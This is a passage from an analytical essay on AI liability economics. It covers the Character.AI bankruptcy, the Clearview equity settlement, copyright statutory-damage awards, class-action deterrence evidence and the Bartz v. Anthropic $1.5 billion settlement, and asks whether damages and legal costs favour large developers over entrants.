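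Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings gave no details of the terms and contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

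On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company's accounts suggest that the main cause was running costs above its revenue rather than liability. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Computing cost it $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after it had stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting open-weight ones.

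Computing alone thus cost more than the company had ever earned. The lawsuits used up more cash, and the prospect of further claims can't have helped it raise money. But with these accounts, the company would have needed new investors every year even if nobody had sued it.

The bankruptcy also shows how little can be left for claimants. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bids were more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for the platform, and $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the first bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023,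 but the two sales would bring in less than $45 million in cash, which equals about five months of its recent losses.

Others will be paid from that money before families with unpaid claims. Lenders with a claim on particular assets generally come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Ordinary creditors, including most people with injury claims, share what remains in proportion to what they are owed. If $20 million remained for $200 million of claims, each creditor would receive ten cents on the dollar. Character.AI listed more than 200 parties as possible creditors or others to notify.

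Claimants can't expect to pursue the new owner either. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice published by the company, describes a proposed sale of the assets free of existing claims "to the fullest extent authorized" by bankruptcy law. If the court approves the sale at hearings scheduled for 7 and 8 December, the platform will keep running for its adult users, without the accounts of people under 18. Customers will still have the product, so bankruptcy won't have removed a competitor, as the second premise assumes it would. The new owner will still have to pay for any harm it causes after the sale.

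Some families may do better because Google, which had far more money than Character.AI, was also a party to the January settlements. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much Google contributed or whether the families had been paid in full by October. A wealthy co-defendant can pay what a start-up can't, and so has a reason to check the safety of any start-up it works with. It may also decide that working with a small developer isn't worth the risk.

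### Clearview AI

The Clearview AI case shows another way for victims to reach a company's future value. The company collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them and built a facial recognition service for the police. Plaintiffs in a class action accused it of breaking privacy laws, including Illinois's law on biometric data. The potential damages were far more than Clearview could pay, and the lawyers for the class said it didn't have the cash for fair compensation.

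The two sides agreed instead to give the class a stake equivalent to 23% of Clearview, worth $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in March 2025. The class can collect if Clearview goes public, is sold or is liquidated. A court-appointed representative can instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue over a limited period.

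In the model, this raises what the company can lose from A towards A + V. If the developer with $20 million in cash were worth $80 million in total, allowing courts to award shares as well as cash would raise what it could lose from below the $62.5 million threshold for taking the precaution to above it. Existing shareholders would own less of the company, but the company would survive and keep competing.

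Victims paid in shares are paid well only if the business prospers. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the Clearview settlement, partly because it gave the class an interest in the success of the company that had used their faces. The shares could also become worthless. A 23% stake in Character.AI would have been worth $230 million at its 2023 valuation, but shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy and the stake would probably be worth nothing now. Payment in shares therefore works best for a company that is short of cash but still growing.

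### When the largest developers cannot pay

The biggest developers can pay for the kinds of harm that have reached court so far. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $96 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2024, enough to cover about 9,600 deaths at the regulators' $10 million per life. It could also borrow, sell shares or pay from its profits. Character.AI's cash from the two sales would cover only four deaths, even if all of it went to the families.

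*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no AI company could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe alone. An AI system could help someone attack infrastructure or spread a virus, and the paper uses Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic to show the scale of such disasters. Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, which is more than Alphabet's 2024 reserves, though a company of that size might be able to pay it over several years. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 90 times Menlo Ventures' estimate of what businesses worldwide spend on AI in a year.

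A company's stock market value is a poor guide to what it could pay after such an event. Much of that value reflects the future profits investors expect, which would fall sharply if the developer's model had just caused a disaster and might be banned. If a developer worth $500 billion lost 80% of its value, victims could collect at most $100 billion.

Even a very rich developer can therefore have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance for a year. The precaution would prevent $800 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the expected losses of a developer with $500 billion to lose by only $25 million, so the developer skips it. The precaution would be worthwhile only for a developer with at least $2 trillion to lose. For risks this large,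 the $500 billion developer is in much the same position as the developer with $20 million in the earlier example.

A government might rescue a leading developer after a disaster, because too many businesses depended on its models or because the government didn't want to lose ground to a foreign rival, but it would be much less likely to rescue a start-up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue. Lenders and customers who expected a rescue would also be more comfortable dealing with the largest developers, giving those developers an advantage over entrants with equally good products.

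## What statutory damages are for and what courts award

In the cases discussed so far, a court sets damages after the victim has proved how much harm the company did. Statutory damages are instead an amount or range that a law sets in advance for each violation, and the victim doesn't have to prove how large the harm was. The copyright claims that Anthropic settled and the Illinois biometric claims against Clearview AI both arose under such laws.

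### Why legislatures fix a sum

Some harms are real but hard to price. Buhai's *Statutory Damages* gives the examples of a neighbour who kills a mongrel that a two-year-old adored and a nightclub that turns someone away because of race. A person whose photographs ended up in a facial recognition database would also struggle to put a figure on the loss.

Other harms are easy to price but too small to sue over. Few copyright owners would hire a lawyer over a 99-cent song, so a company that copied a million of them might never face a claim. A statutory award of several hundred dollars makes the case worth bringing.

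A known sum can also guide behaviour, because a company can look up the cost of a violation before committing one. *Announcing Remedies* (Bray, 2012) adds that a known sum spares victims the "costs of telling", the strain of having to prove to a court how badly they suffered.

The multiplier formula gives the right award by dividing the harm by the share of harms for which the company pays. If a chatbot leaks private messages, each leak does $50 of harm, and the developer pays for one leak in ten, the award for each leak it pays for should be $500. A legislature can calculate this once for a whole class of cases, so courts don't have to estimate the harm or the share in each one.

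A fixed sum doesn't adjust to the harm in each case. If a leak did $5 of harm, $500 is ten times what deterrence requires, and if it did $5,000 of harm, $500 is only a hundredth. The sum also becomes too high if victims get better at collecting or the developer makes each leak less harmful.

None of these errors favours large developers as such, because the total owed still grows in proportion to the number of customers. A developer's size matters when that total is uncertain, or when the worst case is more than a small company can pay.

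### What American courts award for copyright infringement

The best evidence comes from the US Copyright Act. An owner who registered the work in time can choose between statutory damages and actual damages, which include the infringer's profits. Statutory damages are normally $750 to $30,000 for each work. They can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, and rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Courts take wilful infringement to include reckless disregard of the owner's rights. Within those limits, Congress required only that the amount be one the court "considers just".

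Because the owner can choose between actual and statutory damages, a statutory award can easily be too high but is seldom too low. In 2015 a jury in a software dispute valued a licence for 93 works at $35.6 million, while statutory damages at $30,000 a work came to $2.79 million. An owner who can prove a loss that large can ask for actual damages instead.

*Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act* (Brady, Germano and Sprigman, 2022) covers 277 awards that judges and juries made in contested cases between January 2009 and May 2020. The most common award was $750 per work, and the median was $5,874. Nearly a fifth of the awards were above $30,000, which pulled the mean up to $23,848, about four times the median.

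| Type of award | Number | Median per work | Middle half of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement | 12 | $200 | $200–$698 |
| Neither innocent nor wilful | 110 | $3,000 | $750–$7,400 |
| Wilful infringement | 155 | $10,000 | $3,000–$60,000 |
| All awards by judges | 200 | $3,775 | $1,250–$10,000 |
| All awards by juries | 77 | $20,000 | $6,000–$99,830 |

Some of the gap between judges' and juries' awards comes from the cases they hear. Judges decided nearly all the cases against bars, restaurants and others that performed songs without a licence, and awards in those cases are low. Without them, the median award for wilful infringement was $24,856 from judges and $50,970 from juries. Copyright owners may also take a case to a jury because the defendant looks especially bad, so we can't conclude from the data that juries award more than judges in identical cases.

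Awards were much easier to predict when the court knew what a licence would have cost. Judges awarded an average of 2.4 times the unpaid fee in the song-performance cases and 2.3 times in a few television cases. In the formula above, a multiplier of 2.4 would be right if infringers paid about 42% of the time. Brady and colleagues doubt that courts reason this way, since judges seldom seem to consider how many infringers escape. In the few photography cases with evidence of a fee, awards were unrelated to the fee.

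For printed materials, the category closest to the books used to train language models, the median was only $1,214, but the middle half of awards ran from $750 to $52,500. The median would therefore be a poor guide to what an AI developer would owe if it lost such a case. Brady and colleagues want courts to press both sides for evidence of the actual loss. Damages would then roughly match the loss and the infringer's profits in ordinary cases, and be a multiple of them in wilful ones. *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages* is more critical, and argues that neither difficulty of proof nor retribution nor deterrence adequately justifies the present scheme.

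The sample covers only a small part of copyright disputes. It leaves out settlements, cases the defendant won, and 2,701 default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't contest the case. There were almost ten of these default judgments for every award in the study. Only 13 of the awards involved more than 100 works, so the sample is a weak guide to a suit over a training set. Within the sample, awards per work tended to fall as the number of works rose, from a median of $10,000 for a single work to $3,000 for more than a dozen.

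The top of the range probably matters more in settlement talks than in court. Depoorter (2019), in *Copyright Enforcement in the Digital Age*, found that 80% of plaintiffs alleged wilful infringement, while courts found it in 2% of the cases that plaintiffs won. He concluded that plaintiffs cite the highest awards to frighten risk-averse defendants into generous settlements. The 2% is hard to reconcile with Brady and colleagues' data, in which 56% of awards were for wilful infringement. The two studies select their cases differently, and 2% is not a reliable estimate of a developer's chance of a wilful finding if it contests a claim and loses.

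### Who gets the money in consumer class actions

Fixed sums are also common in American consumer law, where lawyers often combine many people's claims into a class action. *High Cost, Little Compensation, No Harm to Deter* (Johnston, 2017) examines the court records of about 500 consumer class actions filed in the federal court for northern Illinois from 2010 to 2012. It focuses on four federal laws that let people collect without proving harm. In 45% of the filings under these laws, the plaintiffs alleged no harm. None of the cases went to trial.

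Federal law required cash machines to display a notice of fees on the screen and another on or near the machine, usually a sticker. Lawyers photographed machines without stickers and sued for up to $1,000 per customer. In the settlements, only about one in ten class members received anything, and the lawyers' fees exceeded the total paid to class members. Congress repealed the sticker requirement in December 2012.

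Johnston reports that lawyers' fees averaged 300% to 400% of what class members received in some types of case. Those averages give a tiny settlement as much weight as a huge one. His totals look less extreme:

| Subject of the law | Paid to class members | Fees of the class's lawyers | Fees as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-machine notices | $0.17m | $0.20m | 117% |
| Credit reports and card receipts | $6.06m | $3.82m | 63% |
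| Debt collection | $1.37m | $0.79m | 58% |
| Automated calls, texts and faxes | $188.96m | $76.95m | 41% |

In the largest class actions without alleged harm, 85% to 90% of class members still got nothing, generally because they never filled in a claim form. This is a serious failure of compensation, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on how much the company pays rather than who receives it. However, defendants usually keep unclaimed money, so they paid less than the announced settlement amounts. In the credit-report and receipt cases, class members received on average 37% of the announced amount.

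Johnston's most important observation for small developers is that most defendants in the cases about missing notices and similar formalities were small or medium-sized firms. These firms may never have heard of the rule they broke, and a penalty can't influence a company that doesn't know about it.

Some of these suits would now fail. *Cotter on Nominal Damages* (Cotter 2023) explains that the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people seeking statutory damages under the credit-reporting law must show "concrete harm". The ruling concerns who may sue in federal court, and state courts have their own rules.

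### Whether such suits change what companies do

For *A View from Within the Fortune 500* (2014), Simard sent a questionnaire to the chief lawyer of every company on the 2011 Fortune 500 list and received 49 replies. She asked about all class actions in which each claim is too small to bring alone, whether or not a statute set the damages.

Companies found new kinds of claim hard to foresee. For suits based on untested legal theories, 75% of companies rated their ability to anticipate the claims as low, while for suits that followed a well-established pattern, 75% rated it as high. Yet of the 25 companies that said whether they had faced a similar suit before, 84% had. Simard also found that the 16 companies that followed their competitors' lawsuits closely, and used what they learned, were no better at staying out of court than the rest.

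Simard concluded that these class actions may deter less than people expect. The 84% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the question was about occasions when a company had been sued. A company that changed its conduct after one suit and was never sued again wouldn't appear in that figure. Some repeat suits may also have been about conduct from before the first. Only a tenth of the companies replied, and those that did had a reason to play down the value of suing them.

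Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, draws the opposite lesson from Simard's survey, because a quarter of the companies rated their foresight as moderate or high even with untested theories. He also reviews studies of how companies behaved. One, on white bread prices from 1965 to 1976, found that a larger federal antitrust budget went with lower mark-ups only once companies also faced private class actions, whose settlements were almost ten times the government's fines. Two others found that after the Supreme Court shielded some foreign companies from American securities class actions in 2010, those companies told their shareholders less. He found one contrary study, in which Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones despite a weaker threat of suits.

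A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published Fitzpatrick's paper with support from an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association. Fitzpatrick has also been an expert witness in dozens of class actions. Johnston's and Simard's articles appeared in university law reviews, and their acknowledgements list no outside funder.

The studies Fitzpatrick cites are better evidence of deterrence than a survey, because they track prices and disclosures rather than opinions. But they concern price-fixing and securities fraud, where damages depend on the victims' losses. They show that companies respond to the threat of a large collective claim, but not whether a fixed sum per violation deters them as well.

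In an experiment by Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel, which Simard describes, players repeatedly chose how much to pay into a common fund, and one player could then take money from those who had paid too little. Cooperation declined when that player could recover only their own loss and held steady when they could recover the whole group's loss. It rose when they could take an offender's income regardless of harm. But some players used this power against people who had behaved well, and the rise was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for that. Damages not tied to harm may therefore be powerful but also fall on people who did nothing wrong.

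### Clear penalties and wide ranges

Bray's argument helps explain when a fixed penalty should work. As Brady and colleagues summarise it, a legislature can sensibly commit to a massive penalty if it knows what companies ought to do but not how much harm they cause by doing otherwise. Well-informed companies will build systems to avoid the penalty. If the duty is clear, a careful entrant pays for those systems but not the penalty.

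A rule that a chatbot must give a crisis-line number to any user who mentions suicide would fit this description. A duty to make a companion chatbot "reasonably safe" wouldn't, because developers don't yet know what a court would accept. Smaller companies also need to hear about the rule, and judging by Johnston's cash-machine operators, many probably won't.

A very wide range of possible awards defeats the purpose of announcing penalties in advance. A well-informed company can't assume that a court will choose the top figure, so the threat does little to deter it, and a less informed company can't tell where in the range its own conduct would fall. So Bray doubts that his case for announced penalties extends to American copyright law, where the highest award is 200 times the ordinary minimum.

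The range is especially troublesome when the law is unsettled. Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying parts of its Java code into the Android phone system. Google won in the trial court, lost on appeal, won before a jury, lost on appeal again and finally won in the Supreme Court in 2021. Few start-ups could survive eleven years of litigation, even if they were right, so the companies that get to test the law will mostly be large. Brady and colleagues worry that defendants who can't survive a long case will settle or avoid lawful copying altogether, leaving courts fewer chances to clarify what is lawful.

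A hypothetical case shows what the range could cost a small developer. An owner claims that a start-up copied 100 works, and the start-up has an even chance of losing. If it loses, it has an 80% chance of owing $5,000 per work and a 20% chance of owing $100,000 per work. The average award after a loss is therefore $24,000 per work, close to the mean that Brady and colleagues found.

A large developer would expect to pay half of $2.4 million, or $1.2 million, and should be willing to settle for about that plus the legal costs it would save. Now suppose the start-up has $5 million in assets and its owners expect another $20 million of future value. The lower award would cost it $500,000, but the higher one would be $10 million and would destroy the company. Its expected loss is

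0.5 × (0.8 × $0.5m + 0.2 × $25m) = $2.7 million

The start-up would therefore pay more than twice as much as the large developer to settle the same claim. This supports the premise that damages burden small developers more, but the extra burden comes from the range of possible awards. If the law fixed the award at $24,000 per work, the start-up would owe $2.4 million if it lost the case, and it would survive. Its expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, the same as the large developer's.

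A start-up with the same assets but no future value to protect could bargain harder than the large developer. It could not pay the higher award in full, so its expected loss under the wide range would be only $0.7 million.

Congress has created one narrower alternative, the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that can award no more than $15,000 per work and $30,000 per case. But both sides must agree to use it, and an owner who can threaten to seek $150,000 per work in federal court has little reason to agree.

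The predictability of a fixed sum protects a small developer only if it can pay the total. If the claim in the example covered 500 works, an award of $24,000 each would come to $12 million, and the start-up would fail if it lost. Under the wide range, a losing start-up would have an 80% chance of owing $2.5 million, which it could survive.

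## Statutory damages added up across many victims

Almost any developer could pay American statutory damages for copying one book, even at the $150,000 maximum. But a training set can contain hundreds of thousands of books, and a single class action can cover them all.

### From one book to half a million

The total is the number of works multiplied by the award for each. For 500,000 works, the copyright range gives:

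| Award per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $75 billion |

At this scale, a jury that adds $1,000 to the award for each book adds $500 million to the bill.

Copyright damages grow with the number of works copied, not the number of customers. A start-up that copied 500,000 books could owe as much as Google would for the same books, even with a thousandth of Google's revenue. Copyright liability is therefore a fixed cost, like the cost of training a model, and it takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest developers. This is an exception to the rule that damages take about the same share of revenue from developers of any size.

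### Why defendants settle

Combining claims also makes the outcome riskier for the company. Suppose 500,000 owners each have an even chance of winning $3,000. On average, the company would pay $750 million whether they sue separately or together. If courts decided each case independently, wins and losses would mostly offset each other, and the total would typically be within about $1 million of that average. In a class action with one verdict, the company would owe either $1.5 billion or nothing.

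If the damages from one claim have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of σ, the total for n claims has a standard deviation of σ√n when the claims are independent and σn when they stand or fall together. With 500,000 claims, a class action is about 700 times as risky by this measure as independent suits. Real cases would share some legal questions, so separate verdicts wouldn't be fully independent. Most owners would also never sue alone, which is why class actions exist.

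A company that couldn't survive a large award will pay well above the expected award to avoid that risk. The lawyers for the class also take a risk, because they pay for years of work and recover nothing if they lose. But they usually have other cases that can offset a loss, while the defendant may have only one business.

Sheila Scheuerman argued in *Due Process Forgotten* (2009) that combining statutory damages with class actions deters too much, because each is already meant to make small claims worth bringing. In the earlier example of the leaking chatbot, a $500 award for $50 of harm made up for the nine victims in ten who never collect. If a class action then collects $500 for each of the ten, the developer pays ten times the harm it did, and may spend far too much on avoiding leaks or withdraw a useful product.

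Her argument is strongest when the class includes nearly everyone the company harmed. If many victims are outside the class, some of the multiplier is still justified.

### Limits on the total

The best-known example of total damages out of proportion to the harm comes from Illinois. The state's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its employees scan their fingerprints to use company computers and see their pay records. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million per worker.

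The judges noted that trial courts could award less, and they urged the legislature to look at the question. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. Under that rule, total damages for 9,500 workers would range from $9.5 million to $47.5 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

The amendment matters for AI products that repeatedly recognise the same person. If a voice assistant took a voiceprint from 10,000 Illinois users 500 times each, damages of $1,000 would total $5 billion if counted per scan, but $10 million if counted per person. The singer Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, an AI developer whose product generates songs from written descriptions, relies partly on the Illinois law, and 16 more plaintiffs joined in November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

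Judges can also reduce a total under the US Constitution. A jury found that ViSalus, a marketer of weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 unlawful automated calls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, it owed $925 million. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a total "wholly disproportioned to the offense" can be unconstitutional even if each individual award is lawful. It told the trial judge to reconsider the ViSalus total.

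The same court applied this test to a smaller case, *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, in 2024. A jury had found that the makers of the drink Joint Juice misled buyers in New York about its benefits. The buyers had paid about $1.5 million for 166,249 units. Statutory damages of $550 per unit would have totaled $91.4 million, but the trial judge awarded $50 per unit, or $8.3 million. The appeals court upheld the verdict but sent the reduced award back for reconsideration.

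The constitutional limit helps a company only after it has lost at trial, and only if it can afford to keep litigating. The limit also depends on what a judge considers proportionate, so a defendant can't calculate it in advance, which makes it little help to a start-up negotiating a settlement. The Illinois amendment lowers the maximum before anyone sues, so a small company can use it in negotiations without paying for a trial.

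### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Court documents showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. It had also bought and scanned millions of books.

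In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Fair use is an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Alsup set a December trial on Anthropic's liability for the piracy.

In July he allowed the three writers to represent a class of authors and publishers. The class covered only the piracy, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and only books with a standard identification number and a US copyright registration. The registration had to be made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions reduced about seven million works to 482,460, mainly because most of the books had no US registration, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*.

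For that number of works, Anthropic faced statutory damages of between $362 million and $72.4 billion. The class that Alsup certified could never have won the $1 trillion that news reports gave as the maximum, which is roughly $150,000 for each of seven million works.

Anthropic could not have paid $72.4 billion. It had just raised $13 billion, was still losing money, and told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported. Even the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work, or $14.5 billion in total, would have exceeded the amount it had just raised.

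The two sides announced a deal in August 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. A simplified calculation shows why that could look cheap. Suppose Anthropic was sure to lose and expected either the lowest or the highest award. If p is the chance of the highest, the expected cost of a trial in billions of dollars is

0.362 × (1 − p) + 72.4 × p

This equals 1.5 when p is about 1.6%. A company that cared only about its expected cost should therefore have accepted the deal if it thought the worst outcome had at least a 2% chance. The possibility that a judge would later reduce a huge award weakens the case for settling, but appeals would have taken years and might have failed.

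The settlement comes to $3,109 per work, about four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. That is between the median awards Brady and colleagues found for printed materials ($1,214) and for all works ($5,874). The settlement covers only what Anthropic did with the listed books before 25 August 2025. It does not license future training or protect Anthropic from claims that Claude's output infringes copyright.

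Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, finding that the deal offered "meaningful relief", according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

The settlement directs money to its intended recipients far more efficiently than the consumer class actions that Johnston studied, where most class members got nothing. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. The court set aside about $101.5 million for the lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is just under 7% of the fund, and the lawyers had sought up to 25%. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per work, were due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, with about 30% of each award to follow.

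It is unclear whether Scheuerman's objection applies to the Anthropic settlement. Very few owners went unpaid because they failed to file a claim, but the registration rule had already excluded most of the affected owners. Divided by all seven million downloads, the settlement is about $214 per book, which is far less than the $3,109 for each book it covered but still roughly ten times the price of a book. Anthropic paid more than deterrence required only if companies that pirate books have to pay for much more than a tenth of what they take. Nobody knows that share. Anthropic's downloads came to light through a lawsuit, and a less prominent company's might never have been discovered.

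### What the settlement cost Anthropic

Anthropic's finances changed greatly between the agreement and the last payment. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*, gave the company's figures at the time of the deal. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) gives the size of its IPO, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) gives its stock market value.

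| Measure | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the September 2025 rate | $5bn | 30% |
| Funding raised in September 2025 | $13bn | 12% |
| Valuation in September 2025 | $183bn | 0.8% |
| Share offering in November 2026 | $81.3bn | 1.8% |
| Stock market value after the first day of trading | $1,750bn | 0.09% |

The settlement was a heavy expense for Anthropic in 2025, but the company grew so much that it was a minor one by late 2026. The payments were spread out, so Anthropic could make the larger ones after it had grown. It owed $300 million within days of preliminary approval, another $300 million after final approval, and $450 million by September 2026. The last $450 million was due by September 2027 or within 30 days of the company's going public, whichever came first, and going public moved the deadline to December 2026.

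Paying in instalments can therefore help a young company afford large damages, as can paying with a share of its future value, which Clearview's victims accepted. But instalments only help a company that investors expect to grow. Anthropic was also able to raise $13 billion while the claim was pending, which very few start-ups could do.

### Later payouts in AI copyright cases

The next settlements, in the music industry, combined payment with permission to train. Universal Music settled in October 2025 with Udio, which also generates songs. Udio paid compensation and took licences for Universal's recordings and compositions, according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. Warner Music then settled with both Udio and Suno. Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music under its Warner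 deal by September 2026.

Settling with one copyright owner doesn't stop others from suing. In late November 2026, Suno still faced nine music cases in three courts, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Copyright owners had brought more than 70 suits against AI companies by the end of 2025. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026) attributes most of that month's new suits to music publishers. When Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the Anthropic settlement in July, cases against Google, Meta, Midjourney, Perplexity and OpenAI were still pending, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

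These cases involve companies of very different sizes, and their outcomes will be better evidence of the effects on entrants than Anthropic's was. So far, Suno and Udio show that smaller developers can survive a claim by agreeing to pay for licences. But this means a song generator now needs the consent of a few large music companies, which can decide which developers to deal with.

### Whether the settlement protects rich developers

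Many commentators thought the Anthropic deal favoured well-funded companies. Siegler, in *A Cynical Read on Anthropic's Book Settlement*, argued that only OpenAI, the technology giants and perhaps xAI could afford a similar sum, and wondered whether Anthropic had deliberately set a price that its smaller rivals couldn't pay. The economist Joy Buchanan suggested on Econlib that the threat of such claims would push developers towards licensing, raise their costs and concentrate the industry among companies with billions in funding. Luke McDonagh of the London School of Economics told Nolan that $3,000 per work was manageable for Anthropic but might be less so for smaller firms.

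A company facing even a small chance of owing $72 billion had reason enough to pay $1.5 billion, so the motive Siegler suggests isn't needed to explain the deal. The worry about smaller firms is reasonable whatever Anthropic's motives were. At the same rate, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that had copied the same books would owe 30 times its revenue, while Anthropic owed less than a third of its own.

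That start-up would be paying for piracy, though, which a newcomer can choose to avoid. Alsup held that Anthropic could have trained on the same books lawfully if it had bought them. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put the average price of a book at about $20 and told Bloomberg Government, "They should've just bought them." At that price, the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost about $9.6 million, and seven million books would have cost about $140 million, before scanning costs.

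An entrant that buys its books thus pays less than 1% of what Anthropic paid for them. Without the threat of damages, it would compete with rivals that had taken the same books for free. Large damages protect the entrant from that disadvantage, as long as rivals that are hard to catch also have to pay them.

Buying those 482,460 books lawfully would take nearly half the cash of a start-up with $20 million in the bank, but would be a negligible cost for a frontier developer. Few start-ups need such a library, though, because those that build applications on someone else's model or adapt an open-weight one don't train from scratch. A developer that does train from scratch can begin with books whose copyright has expired, or buy a smaller collection. A company that can't afford $10 million for books probably can't afford the computing it would need either, which costs much more.

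James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, offered a different reassurance, telling Nolan that the payment was "not so big as to threaten Anthropic's viability or competitive position." He turned out to be right, but his remark is only about Anthropic. The same outcome would be expected if large damages entrench rich companies, since a rich company can pay and carry on. The reply to Buchanan and Siegler rests instead on the low price of obeying the law, which matters to companies of every size.

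That reply depends on Alsup's ruling, but his decision on training binds only the three named writers, and other owners can still argue that training on their books requires a licence. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, sees judges converging on the view that training transforms the original works enough to favour fair use, but still disagreeing sharply on other points, including piracy. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge treated Meta's downloads from a pirate library as part of its training and found the whole process fair use. Alsup had reached the opposite result about similar downloads by another developer.

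This kind of uncertainty favours incumbents. Wolters Kluwer expects some companies to sign licensing deals that the law may not require, to avoid being sued. OpenAI has signed multimillion-dollar deals with major publishers, partly for that reason. A small developer may be unable to buy the same protection, and the cost of defending a claim can close it before any court awards damages, as happened to the legal-research company Ross Intelligence. A clear ruling that buying a copy is enough would probably help entrants more than reducing the penalty for piracy.

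Timing gives incumbents another advantage. Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and began paying for them in October 2025, when it was worth $183 billion. Whether it trained any released model on them is disputed. If it benefited from the books, the delay worked like a loan that it had to repay only if it succeeded. A newcomer that follows the law must pay for its books at the start, when it has the least money. Lower damages would increase the early copier's advantage, while faster enforcement would reduce it.

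### Books and injuries

The same pattern is unlikely to hold when an AI system injures someone, because a developer cannot remove that risk completely. A developer knows when it is downloading pirated books, and it can remove the risk of piracy claims cheaply by buying lawful copies. Testing and monitoring make a chatbot less likely to encourage a suicidal teenager, but a careful entrant may still cause such a harm and have to defend itself in court.

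Courts also have difficulty combining thousands of injury claims into a class action. Copyright owners whose books were pirated have much the same complaint, so one trial can settle all their claims. A family suing over a death has to prove what the chatbot told a particular person and that this caused the death. Families usually sue for the loss they suffered, not a sum fixed by statute. A developer is therefore less likely to face a single verdict on half a million injuries than on half a million books, and it can learn from the first few injury cases before the rest arrive.

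Privacy claims resemble copyright claims more closely, because one leak can expose millions of conversations and a statute may fix the damages. At $1,000 per person, a leak that exposed every user would cost a start-up with 100,000 users $100 million and a developer with 100 million users $100 billion. Unlike in copyright, the totals are proportional to the number of users, but either could bankrupt the company that owed it.

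## Legal costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm

The damages a developer pays for injuries and leaks usually grow with its number of users, but the cost of answering a single complaint does not. A $2 million defence costs 40% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 million a year and 0.04% for one that earns $5 billion.

Defence costs aren't completely fixed, because people sue a company more often if it has more users. Compliance costs are closer to fixed, because a developer needs one audit of a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Delay is also expensive for a company with nothing else to sell. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month and waits a year for a court ruling before launching loses $6 million, while an incumbent can keep selling its existing products.

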